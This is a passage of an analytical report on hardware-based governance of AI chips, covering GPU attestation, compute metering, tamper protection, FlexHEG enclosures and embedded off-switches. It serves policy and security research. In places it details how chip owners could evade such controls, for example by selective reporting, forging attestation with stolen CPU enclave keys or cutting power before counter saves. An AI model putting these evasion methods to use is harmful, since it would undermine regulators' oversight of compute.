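The study's method also accepts an answer from any GPU of the same model. An owner could leave a registered H100 free to answer challenges and train on another that the regulator doesn't know about. Signing the answer with the registered chip's key would show which GPU answered, but would not reveal the other one.

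### Vouching for the program

Confidential mode hides what happens inside the GPU, but it can provide evidence of what a virtual machine sent there. Suppose a regulator wants proof that a developer ran a required safety test, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model:

1. The two sides agree on the contents of a virtual machine, including the test program and NVIDIA's driver.
2. The server's main processor starts the virtual machine in an enclave and signs a hash of its contents, with the regulator's nonce.
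3. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and sets up an encrypted session.
4. The driver encrypts and authenticates the programs and data it sends, so the machine's operator cannot replace them on the way.
5. The virtual machine signs the test result with a key it has generated. The main processor's signed statement includes a hash of that key, which ties the result to the agreed program.

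If the protections hold, the regulator learns that the agreed program ran and what result it produced, without seeing the model. The regulator still has to review the program carefully, because a badly designed test would pass attestation too.

The same method could cover training data. The program could hash every file it reads and sign the list of hashes. The regulator could then search the list for the hashes of forbidden files, though this would catch only exact copies.

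An attested program can also count its own work. Training a typical language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

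For a cooperative developer, this is probably better than using the GPU's counters, because it works in the mode that disables them and needs no new GPU firmware. But the count includes only what this virtual machine did. It would miss anything the owner ran on the same GPU before the virtual machine started or after it shut down, and anything run on other machines.

### How many GPUs can one enclave cover?

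Ansari, writing in April 2026, repeats an outdated 2024 statement that confidential computing on GPUs does not support work spread across several GPUs.

| Generation | Largest group in one enclave | Encryption between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | No |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 8 GPUs | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA | Yes |

NVIDIA made Protected PCIe generally available for H100 and H200 systems with version 570 of its driver. This mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers the GPUs and the switches that connect them.

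Blackwell's support took longer. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode for up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. But NVIDIA said in its release notes that month that each confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, and that this limit was temporary. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the feature for the B200 and B300.

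Outside tests support this. Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200s in confidential mode and found that it reduced speed by 10% to 13%, entirely because of encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, divided a B300 server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Both teams work for confidential computing companies, so they have some reason to play down its drawbacks, but their results leave little doubt that the feature works.

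For Vera Rubin, the main evidence is still NVIDIA's own description.

A large training run needs many servers. With eight GPUs in each enclave, 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 confidential virtual machines, which would have to check one another's attestations and encrypt everything they exchanged. Exchanging data this way could be slow on Hopper and Blackwell. Large clusters often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly to and from a GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing. Without it, data must pass through the server. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode cut the transfer speed between a B300 and its server from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second for a single process, though several processes together could recover much of the loss. Neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured training across servers.

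Yin and Wang point out that a Blackwell tenant's attestation evidence doesn't cover the software that controls the server's NVLink switches or the routes it has set up. So a regulator could verify the GPUs in one group and still lack signed evidence of how the switches connected them.

A verifier would also have to link evidence from thousands of enclaves. O'Gara and colleagues note that in some large runs only a subset of the GPUs handles the training data. A signed list of files from those machines would provide no information about the rest of the cluster unless the other machines could prove that they belonged to the same run.

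### Counting the chips that report nothing

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s. At peak, an H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a 16-bit number format that is common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. In 30 days, one GPU would do

(4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 10<sup>21</sup> operations,

so 10,000 of them could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in a month. The developer could send honest, correctly signed reports from the other 90,000 GPUs and leave these out. Every report would be true, and the regulator would still miss the entire run.

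O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. A developer could also divide a run between data centres or cloud companies, so that only part of it was visible at each. If the rules limited how many chips could work together, a few compromised devices could secretly pass training updates between clusters that were supposed to be separate.

To prevent this, the regulator would have to start from a list of chips instead of a pile of reports. Every chip on the list would report for every period, even if its total was zero. For each chip that reported nothing, the regulator would assume the most work it could have done. The upper limit on the total would then be

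*C* = *R* + *mFT*,

where *R* is the sum of the reported totals, *m* is the number of silent chips, *F* is a chip's peak speed and *T* is the length of the period. For an H100 over 30 days, *FT* is about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. To keep the unexplained part below a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, the regulator could tolerate no more than 385 silent chips out of 100,000.

That is fewer than 0.4%, which would be a hard standard to meet because chips in large clusters often fail. The developer would need a way to prove that a silent chip was broken, perhaps by handing it over to an inspector. It would also have to turn on any switched-off chips regularly to show that their totals had not changed.

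The formula also covers only chips on the list. Smuggled GPUs, and accelerators from makers outside the scheme, would add nothing to *m*, however much they computed. A building's electricity meter might reveal them, since 10,000 H100s running at their maximum of 700 watts each draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for this coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it would misclassify other heavy computing as AI training.

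## How well would these modules hold against the chip's owner?

An identity check, a location check or a licence works only while the GPU's keys stay secret and its firmware does what the manufacturer intended. The owner may have good reasons to attack both and may have years to do it.

### What the makers promise

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential computing protects the confidentiality and integrity of AI models on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. A promise like this covers only the attacks that the designers decided the product should withstand, which make up its threat model.

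NVIDIA's threat model assumes a fairly strong attacker. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker controls all the server's software outside the tenant's virtual machine. The attacker can also read and alter traffic between the server and the GPU, try to install different firmware, and pull the GPU out and plug it back in.

However, NVIDIA excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult because the package has many dense layers and the attacker would quite likely ruin the chip, but an owner with thousands of GPUs can risk ruining some.

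Proposals that build on confidential mode tend to inherit these exclusions. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of AI models, relies on the H100's attestation. It assumes that the GPU hardware is trustworthy and does not cover attackers who swap GPUs or tap the server's memory.

Designing the GPU to stop unless it has a valid licence would deal with much of the denial-of-service problem, because an owner who disconnected it would only cut off its supply of new licences. The owner could still block firmware updates. Physical attacks are harder to guard against, because a chip that the owner has altered might run without a valid licence or sign false reports.

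The H100 relies heavily on its package staying closed. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it doesn't encrypt the data in its memory or the traffic between GPUs, even in confidential mode. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for reading NVIDIA's proprietary links is probably hard to get. Blackwell encrypts the links, and *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell encrypts the memory too. NVIDIA's white paper refers to keys for encrypting GPU memory, but doesn't make clear whether data stay encrypted in the memory or only on the way in and out.

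For usage control, whether an owner can change the memory matters more than whether they can read it, because it mostly holds the owner's own data. GSP's main program occupies a reserved part of the same memory, so a licence check in that program would also depend on the closed package.

### Four points of failure

Signed firmware can pass secure boot and still contain flaws. If a flaw let the owner's software take over a security processor, any control running there would fail. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed a flaw in AMD's server processors in February 2025 that let someone with administrator access, such as the server's owner, load altered low-level code.

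Outsiders can't easily search NVIDIA's firmware for flaws, because most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues instead examined six routes by which data pass between a virtual machine and an H100. Five exposed information to the server's operator, such as queue information or the timing of transfers. They couldn't judge the sixth, which carries users' own programs, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. They concluded that an attacker could in some cases interfere with the GPU's operations, which they call a partial loss of integrity. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

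These findings give reason to worry about the system's complexity, but they don't show that its root of trust has failed, since the researchers did not take over a security processor or obtain a secret key. However, a control on an H100 would have to last for years, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI is making it easier for attackers to find vulnerabilities.

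An owner who extracted a GPU's identity key could answer location checks from anywhere. Nobody seems to have publicly extracted one from an H100, but a state that had done so would probably keep quiet. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion-beam tools needed for this are getting cheaper. Such tools will also stay on the market, because chip factories need similar ones to find manufacturing faults. But circuits are getting smaller and gaining more layers, which makes the right spot harder to find. Physical fingerprints could identify a GPU without a key, but they are still at an early stage.

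**Signing keys.** An attacker would have to break into NVIDIA or recruit an employee to get the private keys that sign its firmware. In 2022, criminals broke into NVIDIA's network and leaked keys for signing Windows drivers, which others used to make malicious software look genuine. The intruders apparently did not get the keys for GPU firmware, which a careful company would guard much more closely.

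**The CPU enclave.** In confidential mode, the tenant's virtual machine holds the data and controls the GPU, so the GPU's protection depends on the enclave in the server's main processor. Researchers published three physical attacks on such enclaves in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, affected servers with older DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access and control of the operating system to obtain attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors with newer DDR5 memory.

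Chuang and colleagues could use one such key to forge reports that a program was running in an Intel enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work with no enclave protection. They did this by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer, so they didn't have to break a GPU.

The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must first compromise the core of the operating system. This is an obstacle for an intruder but not for the chip's owner, who already controls the operating system.

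Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside their threat models, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors. This puts NVIDIA in an awkward position, because it depends on the CPU makers for protection against devices attached to the server's memory, which Nertney and Mandakolathur list as a goal of confidential computing.

The attacks weaken some governance proposals more than others. Any proposal to verify which program ran depends on the CPU enclave, because the CPU signs the evidence about the virtual machine. An owner with a stolen CPU key could therefore fake evidence that a safety test had run. A licence check inside the GPU's firmware and the GPU's own signature don't depend on the enclave.

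Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a trusted data centre before accepting its attestation. This helps a tenant who can choose an honest host, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because the data centre belongs to the owner the regulator wants to check.

### Does an attack pay across thousands of chips?

A simple formula can test Ansari's argument that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. Suppose an attack costs *F* to develop and *v* to carry out on each chip, including the value of any chips it ruins. For *n* chips, the average cost is

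*F*/*n* + *v*.

The attack pays if this is less than the owner gains from freeing one chip. With more chips, *F*/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *v* stays the same.

Suppose, using invented figures, that freeing a chip is worth $20,000, developing the attack costs $10 million, and the laboratory work costs another $50,000 per chip. The owner would lose money however many chips were freed, because the laboratory work alone costs more than a freed chip is worth. A laboratory that treated one chip a day would also need about 27 years for 10,000 chips. But if the same $10 million produced a firmware file that anyone could copy, *v*, the added cost of each chip, would be close to zero, and freeing 10,000 chips would cost about $1,000 each.

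So the argument depends on whether an attacker has to start again with each chip:

| What the attacker gains | Where it works | Work for each further chip | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's identity key | Wherever someone accepts that GPU's signature | Another extraction | Revoke the certificate |
| A physical change that disables the halt | That GPU | Another alteration | Inspection |
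| A flaw in signed firmware | Every GPU that accepts that version | Almost none | An update, if the owner installs it |
| The firmware-signing key | Every GPU that accepts the key | Almost none | An update that withdraws the key, if the owner installs it |
| One CPU's attestation key | Forged reports for many servers | Almost none | Revoke the key, once somebody notices |

Ansari's argument is convincing for identity keys and physical changes, but it doesn't apply to firmware flaws or stolen signing keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore calls for full protection against attacks that don't require opening the hardware, because those attacks scale.

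Even with identity keys, the number of keys a smuggler needs depends on what the regulator checks. A smuggler who wants 1,000 missing GPUs to pass their location checks needs 1,000 keys. But if a verifier only checks that some genuine H100 is present, one stolen key could sign for any number of machines. A register that linked each key to one GPU in one place would prevent this.

Physical work on each chip isn't always expensive, either. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Rebuilding cards is far easier than altering the circuits inside a chip, but the reports show that people will do physical work on a large scale when *v* is low enough. The cost of attacks on CPU enclaves fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, which is also a reason to distrust high, untested cost estimates. Nobody seems to have published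 an estimate of what it would cost to defeat an H100's protections.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to make reusable attacks less rewarding. Manufacturers could fix the last generation's flaws in each new generation of chips, so that attackers have to start again every two years or so. They could also vary their designs, so that one flaw affects fewer chips. Neither would help with the GPUs that owners already have, which would remain vulnerable for as long as they ran.

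### Levels of tamper protection

O'Gara and colleagues define several levels of protection. Hardware is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to interfere with it, and tamper-resistant if only some do. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to interference, for instance by erasing its keys. Tamper-evident hardware may only leave signs of interference for an inspector to find. By these definitions, the same chip could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but only tamper-resistant against a state.

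The best commercial benchmark is the hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys. The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades the physical protection of such devices:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial construction |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence |
| 3 | The device also erases its secrets if someone opens a cover |
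| 4 | The device detects intrusion from any direction and guards against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The H100 has passed FIPS 140 at Level 2, while the strongest hardware security modules reach Level 4. The standard deals with encryption and keys, so even a higher level would not show that an owner couldn't disconnect the mechanism that halts an unlicensed chip.

GPU makers can't simply copy an HSM's enclosure. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the enclosure would have to release that heat and still keep probes out. Its sensors would need power during shipping and power cuts, and the enclosure would make faults harder to repair.

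False alarms would be a serious problem too. If each enclosure mistakenly detected an attack once in 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or almost three a day. If the response permanently disabled the chip, the owner would lose a working GPU each time.

Even the best HSMs may not withstand attacks by a state. Gekker and colleagues point out that FIPS 140-3 was not designed with such attackers in mind, and that stricter specifications are needed. The experts they consulted ranked a tamper-proof module for storing AI models as the eighth most important priority in AI security, which suggests that the industry doesn't yet have a satisfactory one.

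The level of tamper protection needed depends on what the regulator wants from the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what an owner has done, but that a guarantee about future use requires a tamper response. A regulator can stop trusting a chip's reports once an inspector finds a broken seal, but an owner who openly breaks the seal to escape a licence can still run the chip.

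Tamper evidence also works better against some attacks than others. Suppose an owner has 100,000 GPUs and has altered 1,000 of them. An inspector who examined 300 at random would have a

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one. If the owner had altered only 10, the chance would be about 3%. Random inspections are therefore good at catching attacks that the owner must repeat on many chips. They are bad at catching an owner who takes one GPU apart to find a reusable flaw, especially if the owner can say that the missing GPU broke and went to scrap. The inspector would have to insist on seeing every dead chip.

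### A firm, a smuggler and a state

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their resources. The first tier is companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, or disguise their workloads, and Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle stop them. A generally law-abiding firm also has contracts, auditors and employees who might report it. For such a firm, signed firmware, prompt updates and occasional inspections of tamper-evident chips are probably enough. The H100's existing protections come close to this standard for proving the chip's identity, but they don't provide the meter or halt function that the chip lacks.

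Smugglers belong in the second tier, which covers well-funded groups in countries that tolerate them. Ansari expects them to use commercially available tools for selective physical attacks. Tamper evidence is almost useless here because smugglers hide their chips from inspectors. The chip would have to resist the attack or disable itself, so that unlocking it costs more than the buyer would pay for a working GPU. A smuggler doesn't need a laboratory if somebody else sells a reusable exploit, so this protection could fail suddenly. For now, an H100 runs without a licence, so smugglers have no licensing mechanism to break.

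The third tier is states with specialised chip laboratories. From these states, Ansari considers supply-chain tampering a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips, because a back door added during design or manufacture could spread through a whole production run. Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

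This standard is sensible for a state that admits inspectors and fears discovery, provided the inspectors also account for scrapped chips. It does not help against a state that already has the chips and refuses inspections. Such a state could pay for one reusable attack and apply it to its whole stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that it is unclear how well current GPU enclaves resist determined attackers and that new chips might be needed.

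A control on existing GPUs would at best delay a state like this. The delay could still be useful, because AI accelerators have a working life of around three years, according to O'Gara and colleagues. If an attack took two years to develop, the control would have held for most of the period when the chips were most useful.

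## What would have to be redesigned?

An H100 can already prove its identity and, with help from landmark servers, show roughly where it is. A GPU would need parts that the H100 lacks, or that NVIDIA hasn't documented, to measure its work reliably or to halt that work against its owner's wishes. O'Gara and colleagues discuss most of these parts as subjects for further research.

| Missing part | What it would do | Functions that need it |
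|---|---|---|
| Secure rewritable counter | It keeps a total through a power cut and never returns to an earlier value. | Metering, licensing |
| Trusted clock | It keeps the real date, so that unused licences expire. | Licensing, metering over a fixed period |
| Meter wired to the security processor | It counts the chip's work where neither the driver nor a user's program can reset it. | Metering, licensing |
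| Hardware gate on computation | It stops the arithmetic units unless the security processor approves. | Licensing |
| Tamper detection | It notices when someone opens or probes the hardware, so that the chip can erase its keys or disable itself. | All five functions, if the owner is willing to attack the hardware |
| Support for several signers | It makes the chip accept new firmware or rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. | Licensing, and any function whose rules may change |

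Checking workloads would also need a processor that can see the chip's data and instructions and is fast enough to make sense of them.

Designers could put the new parts next to the GPU, connect them to its existing security processor, or spread them across the whole die.

### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

The best-developed proposal for the board or server is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) introduced the idea of a mechanism that nobody could defeat, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the machine. Decision-makers should also be able to change its rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further for ARIA, a British government research funder.

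Petrie and colleagues' design puts the GPU and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the GPU passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. For example, the processor could certify that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block the GPU unless the owner installed an approved update every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source, perhaps based on Caliptra or OpenTitan, so that outsiders can check it.

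Guarantee processors could also keep a joint count of operations for a whole cluster, but they would have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose GPU A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the processors instead exchange lists with a separate entry for each chip. When A receives B's list, it keeps the higher figure for each chip and gets the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

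The same method could expose some of the work done on unmonitored GPUs. To be used in the monitored cluster, their results would have to enter it as outside data, which the guarantee processors could log, or refuse until an auditor confirmed that they had seen its hash three months earlier. If the rules limited each run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer who tried to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in ten stages would face nine three-month waits, or 27 months in all. But a developer who did the whole run on unmonitored GPUs would avoid the system.

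The guarantee processor also has to check that the GPU did the calculations the developer declared. It could repeat a random sample of them and compare the results. For this, it should ideally be about as fast as one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, which on a B200 provides less than 1% of the chip's computing power.

### What FlexHEG would cost in performance

If data leave the enclosure unencrypted, an owner can read or change them on the way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates the cost of encryption on an H100 as

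share of computing power = 75*B* ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>),

where *B* is the number of bytes to encrypt each second, 75 is the approximate number of operations per byte, and 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> is the number of simple 8-bit operations that an H100 can do in a second.

| What the chip encrypts | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic with the server | 128 GB | 0.5% |
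| NVLink traffic with other GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| Traffic with the GPU's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

The memory figure matters only if the memory is outside the enclosure. Dedicated encryption circuits would probably do better than these rough estimates, but the formula leaves out delays. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting traffic between eight B200s slowed training by 10% to 13%, so the practical slowdown can be several times the theoretical one. Ansari considers it an open engineering question how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

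The FlexHEG proposal roughly guesses that developers might accept 1% to 2% extra cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support for the scheme. If FlexHEG slowed training as much as encryption slowed those B200s, it would need that high-level support.

A cheaper version could put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. These cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon replaces NVIDIA's card with its own in some racks. The card could also read the GPU's memory directly. But it can monitor only the traffic that leaves the server, and the memory readings pass through other components that the owner could tamper with. NVIDIA might also have to change confidential mode, which currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory.

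### The enclosure

A B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat, which limits where the enclosure's wall can go. A thin protective layer could fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, with pipes carrying liquid through the wall. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but staff would have to open it whenever one of the GPUs needed repair, and an attacker who got inside would reach all of them.

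The enclosure could detect a break-in using a fine mesh of wires in its walls, whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another method, in which a transmitter and receiver inside the enclosure measure how radio waves travel between them, and a large change sets off an alarm. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cautions that researchers had tested one such prototype only against metal probes.

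Erasing the keys after an alarm would not stop the owner from using the GPU. The proposal describes three ways to disable the chip as well:

- A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Engineers could add this to existing boards.
- The chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, elements that a high voltage permanently connects, and could stop working if too many of them changed. This would need a new chip design.
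- A small electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, and burn the circuits.

Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Ansari points out that concentrating control in one enclosed processor makes it easier to protect, but if that processor breaks, every GPU it controls stops. One remedy is to use three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority vote. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing two or more would be about 0.03%. The vote would also limit the harm from a back door in one processor, but not from a software flaw that all three shared.

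### Prototypes

Public work on prototypes has focused on individual parts of such a system. The FlexHEG proposal mentions a prototype that measures power use in detail. The directory of PL Network, a network of technology teams, lists a group that is designing tamper-proof AI hardware and says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum. TamperSec develops enclosures to protect AI chips from tampering, according to a job advertisement posted by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. At the 2025 security conference BSides Las Vegas, a speaker presented tests of a GPU self-destruct mechanism made from commercially available products.

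These projects and El-Hadedy's gate for an FPGA accelerator suggest that engineers can build the parts. Combining them into a system that withstands both a skilled attacker and years in a hot data centre is a much bigger task. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still described full on-chip governance as unavailable for most hardware.

### New circuits for the existing security processor

NVIDIA could instead keep its existing security processors and pair them with better circuits. These processors have direct access to the chip's state, and their signals stay inside the die, where an owner would find them hard to alter.

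The meter would need new counters next to the arithmetic units, with a private connection to GSP or another security processor. The counters would also have to hold very large numbers. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so an H100 doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would fill it in just over five hours. The FlexHEG proposal sets aside 96 bits for each chip, enough for about 2.5 million years at that speed.

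The total must also survive a power cut. Manufacturing processes for advanced GPUs don't normally allow flash memory on the same die, so the total would probably have to be stored in a second, smaller chip. The owner could then try to restore an old total. To prevent this, the two chips could share a secret key, and the memory chip would accept a new total only if the GPU had authenticated it and it was higher than the last one. When the GPU started, it would send a nonce, and the memory chip would return the total with a code computed from the total, the nonce and the key.

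If the GPU saved its total once an hour, an owner could get 59 minutes of uncounted work by cutting the power just before each save. Besides the capacitor described earlier, O'Gara and colleagues suggest rounding the total up each time the chip starts, which with hourly saves would mean adding a full hour. An honest owner who restarted the GPU once a month would lose at most 12 hours of allowance a year, and one who kept cutting the power would gain nothing.

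The clock is harder to protect because its speed depends on physical conditions. An owner might heat or cool it, or interfere with its power supply, to make a licence last longer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest continuously correcting the clock for temperature and pressure, and treating abnormal sensor readings as a sign of tampering. A designer might therefore prefer licences that depend on fresh nonces and a work allowance instead of the date.

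The most important new circuit is probably the gate, which should be closed by default. The security processor could, for example, send it a signal every second. If the signal stopped, the gate would block work from reaching the arithmetic units, so an owner who crashed the security processor would stop the GPU instead of removing its restrictions. Engineers would also have to confirm that no work could reach the arithmetic units by another route.

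Supporting several signers requires changing the start of the boot process. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program that counts valid signatures from different authorised parties and accepts an update once it has enough, perhaps three out of five. NVIDIA could put such a program in ordinary firmware. But if the read-only start-up code still accepted NVIDIA's signature alone, NVIDIA could replace the program without asking the other parties. The start-up code would therefore have to check for the required number of signatures, which means new silicon. Alternatively, the parties could use cryptography to divide one signing key among themselves, so that the chip would receive only an ordinary signature.

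These changes would give the GPU a reliable meter and a proper way to halt, but an attacker could still target a single gate. Someone with an ion-beam tool might need to alter only a few circuits on each chip.

### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of gates spread across the die. Each is part of a security block, a small circuit that checks its own licence:

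1. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a separate licence for each nonce.
4. Each block checks its licence with a public key built into its circuits, and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance goes down by one each time the block performs an operation. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

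Every block also does a small but essential job for the chip, known as gated logic. It might add numbers, or send data left if the first bit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. If blocks in one area stop, the results from that area are wrong. An attacker therefore has to bypass the licence checks in most of the blocks while keeping their gated logic working, rather than simply removing the blocks.

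The design takes up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The paper allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks, that gives

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This is a fair estimate of the blocks themselves, but the chip would also need wiring to collect the nonces and distribute the licences. The paper acknowledges that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

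To show that a block is very unlikely to repeat a nonce, the paper assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years:

10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences.

The paper gives the result as 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is ten times too high for these inputs, though about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The mistake makes no practical difference, because the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about 10<sup>−26</sup> with the correct total and 10<sup>−25</sup> with the paper's.

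The number of blocks matters more for the owner's connection to the authoriser. According to the paper, each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes, and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. A data centre disconnected from the internet for security might object to this traffic, because someone could hide stolen data among numbers that are supposed to look random. The authoriser would also have to sign far more licences. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 GPUs and 10,000 blocks on each, it would have to sign a billion before every GPU could work at full strength.

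### How well the blocks would resist attack

Embedded off-switches greatly increase the work of altering a chip. An attacker using voltage glitches would have to defeat thousands of blocks, which could run their checks at different, random times. Many ion-beam tools are also too coarse to edit the smallest circuits on current AI chips. If designers put the licence check right next to the gated logic, a slightly misplaced cut could ruin the chip. The main design stores only a public key, so the blocks contain no secret for an attacker to extract.

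But thousands of blocks do not help if they share a weakness. If an attacker found a flaw in the licence check or stole the authoriser's private key, the same attack might work on every block. The paper therefore recommends mixing several block designs and requiring several signers, as in the firmware scheme.

One alternative design uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 of these bits, and the authoriser sends them back as the licence. After 100 licences, the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits and therefore knows about half of any new selection. Trying every combination of the remaining 25 bits, at one per second, would take about a year. The owner could probably shorten this by resetting the chip until a block's nonce specified mainly bits that earlier licences had revealed.

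The main design relies on elliptic-curve signatures, which now look like a poor choice for a chip that has to last for years. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are broken or badly weakened, the blocks would need a larger curve or a post-quantum algorithm, and either would take more transistors. If a block became ten times larger, for example, 10,000 of them would take up 5% of an H100.

Ansari makes a different criticism of the design, which is that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A manufacturer could also add an enclosure, but this would bring the cooling and repair problems that FlexHEG has.

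### Locking out an honest owner

Any reliable off-switch can also fail and stop a chip that has a valid licence. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks, and each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would lose at least one block. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, that would be 1,000 GPUs. Manufacturers already deal with many defects by turning off the affected part of a chip and using the rest. They could do the same with broken security blocks, provided that turning off a block also turned off the circuits it controlled. Otherwise an attacker could use the repair process to disable the blocks and keep using the chip.

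Losing the authoriser's key would be much worse. The public key in an embedded off-switch is part of the circuitry, so nobody can change it as they could a key stored in firmware, and every chip that depended on the lost key would stop permanently. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. It also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, mainly to limit the damage from theft, which would help if a key were lost too.

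Another safeguard is a basic mode that nobody can revoke, in which an unlicensed chip keeps running, but slowly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the control achieves little if this mode is too fast, and that the manufacturer can't fix a security flaw in the mode without the owners' cooperation.

Chip makers try to find such faults before they manufacture anything. Cox (2026), in *Siemens Veloce proFPGA CS AI Chip Delivers Verification to Trillion‑Cycle Scale*, reports that NVIDIA and Siemens can now test a design for trillions of clock cycles at this stage, though a GPU running at 1.7 GHz completes a trillion cycles in about ten minutes. Engineers can set a counter close to zero to see what happens when a licence expires, but they could still miss a fault that appears only after months of heat and wear.

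### Checking the finished chip

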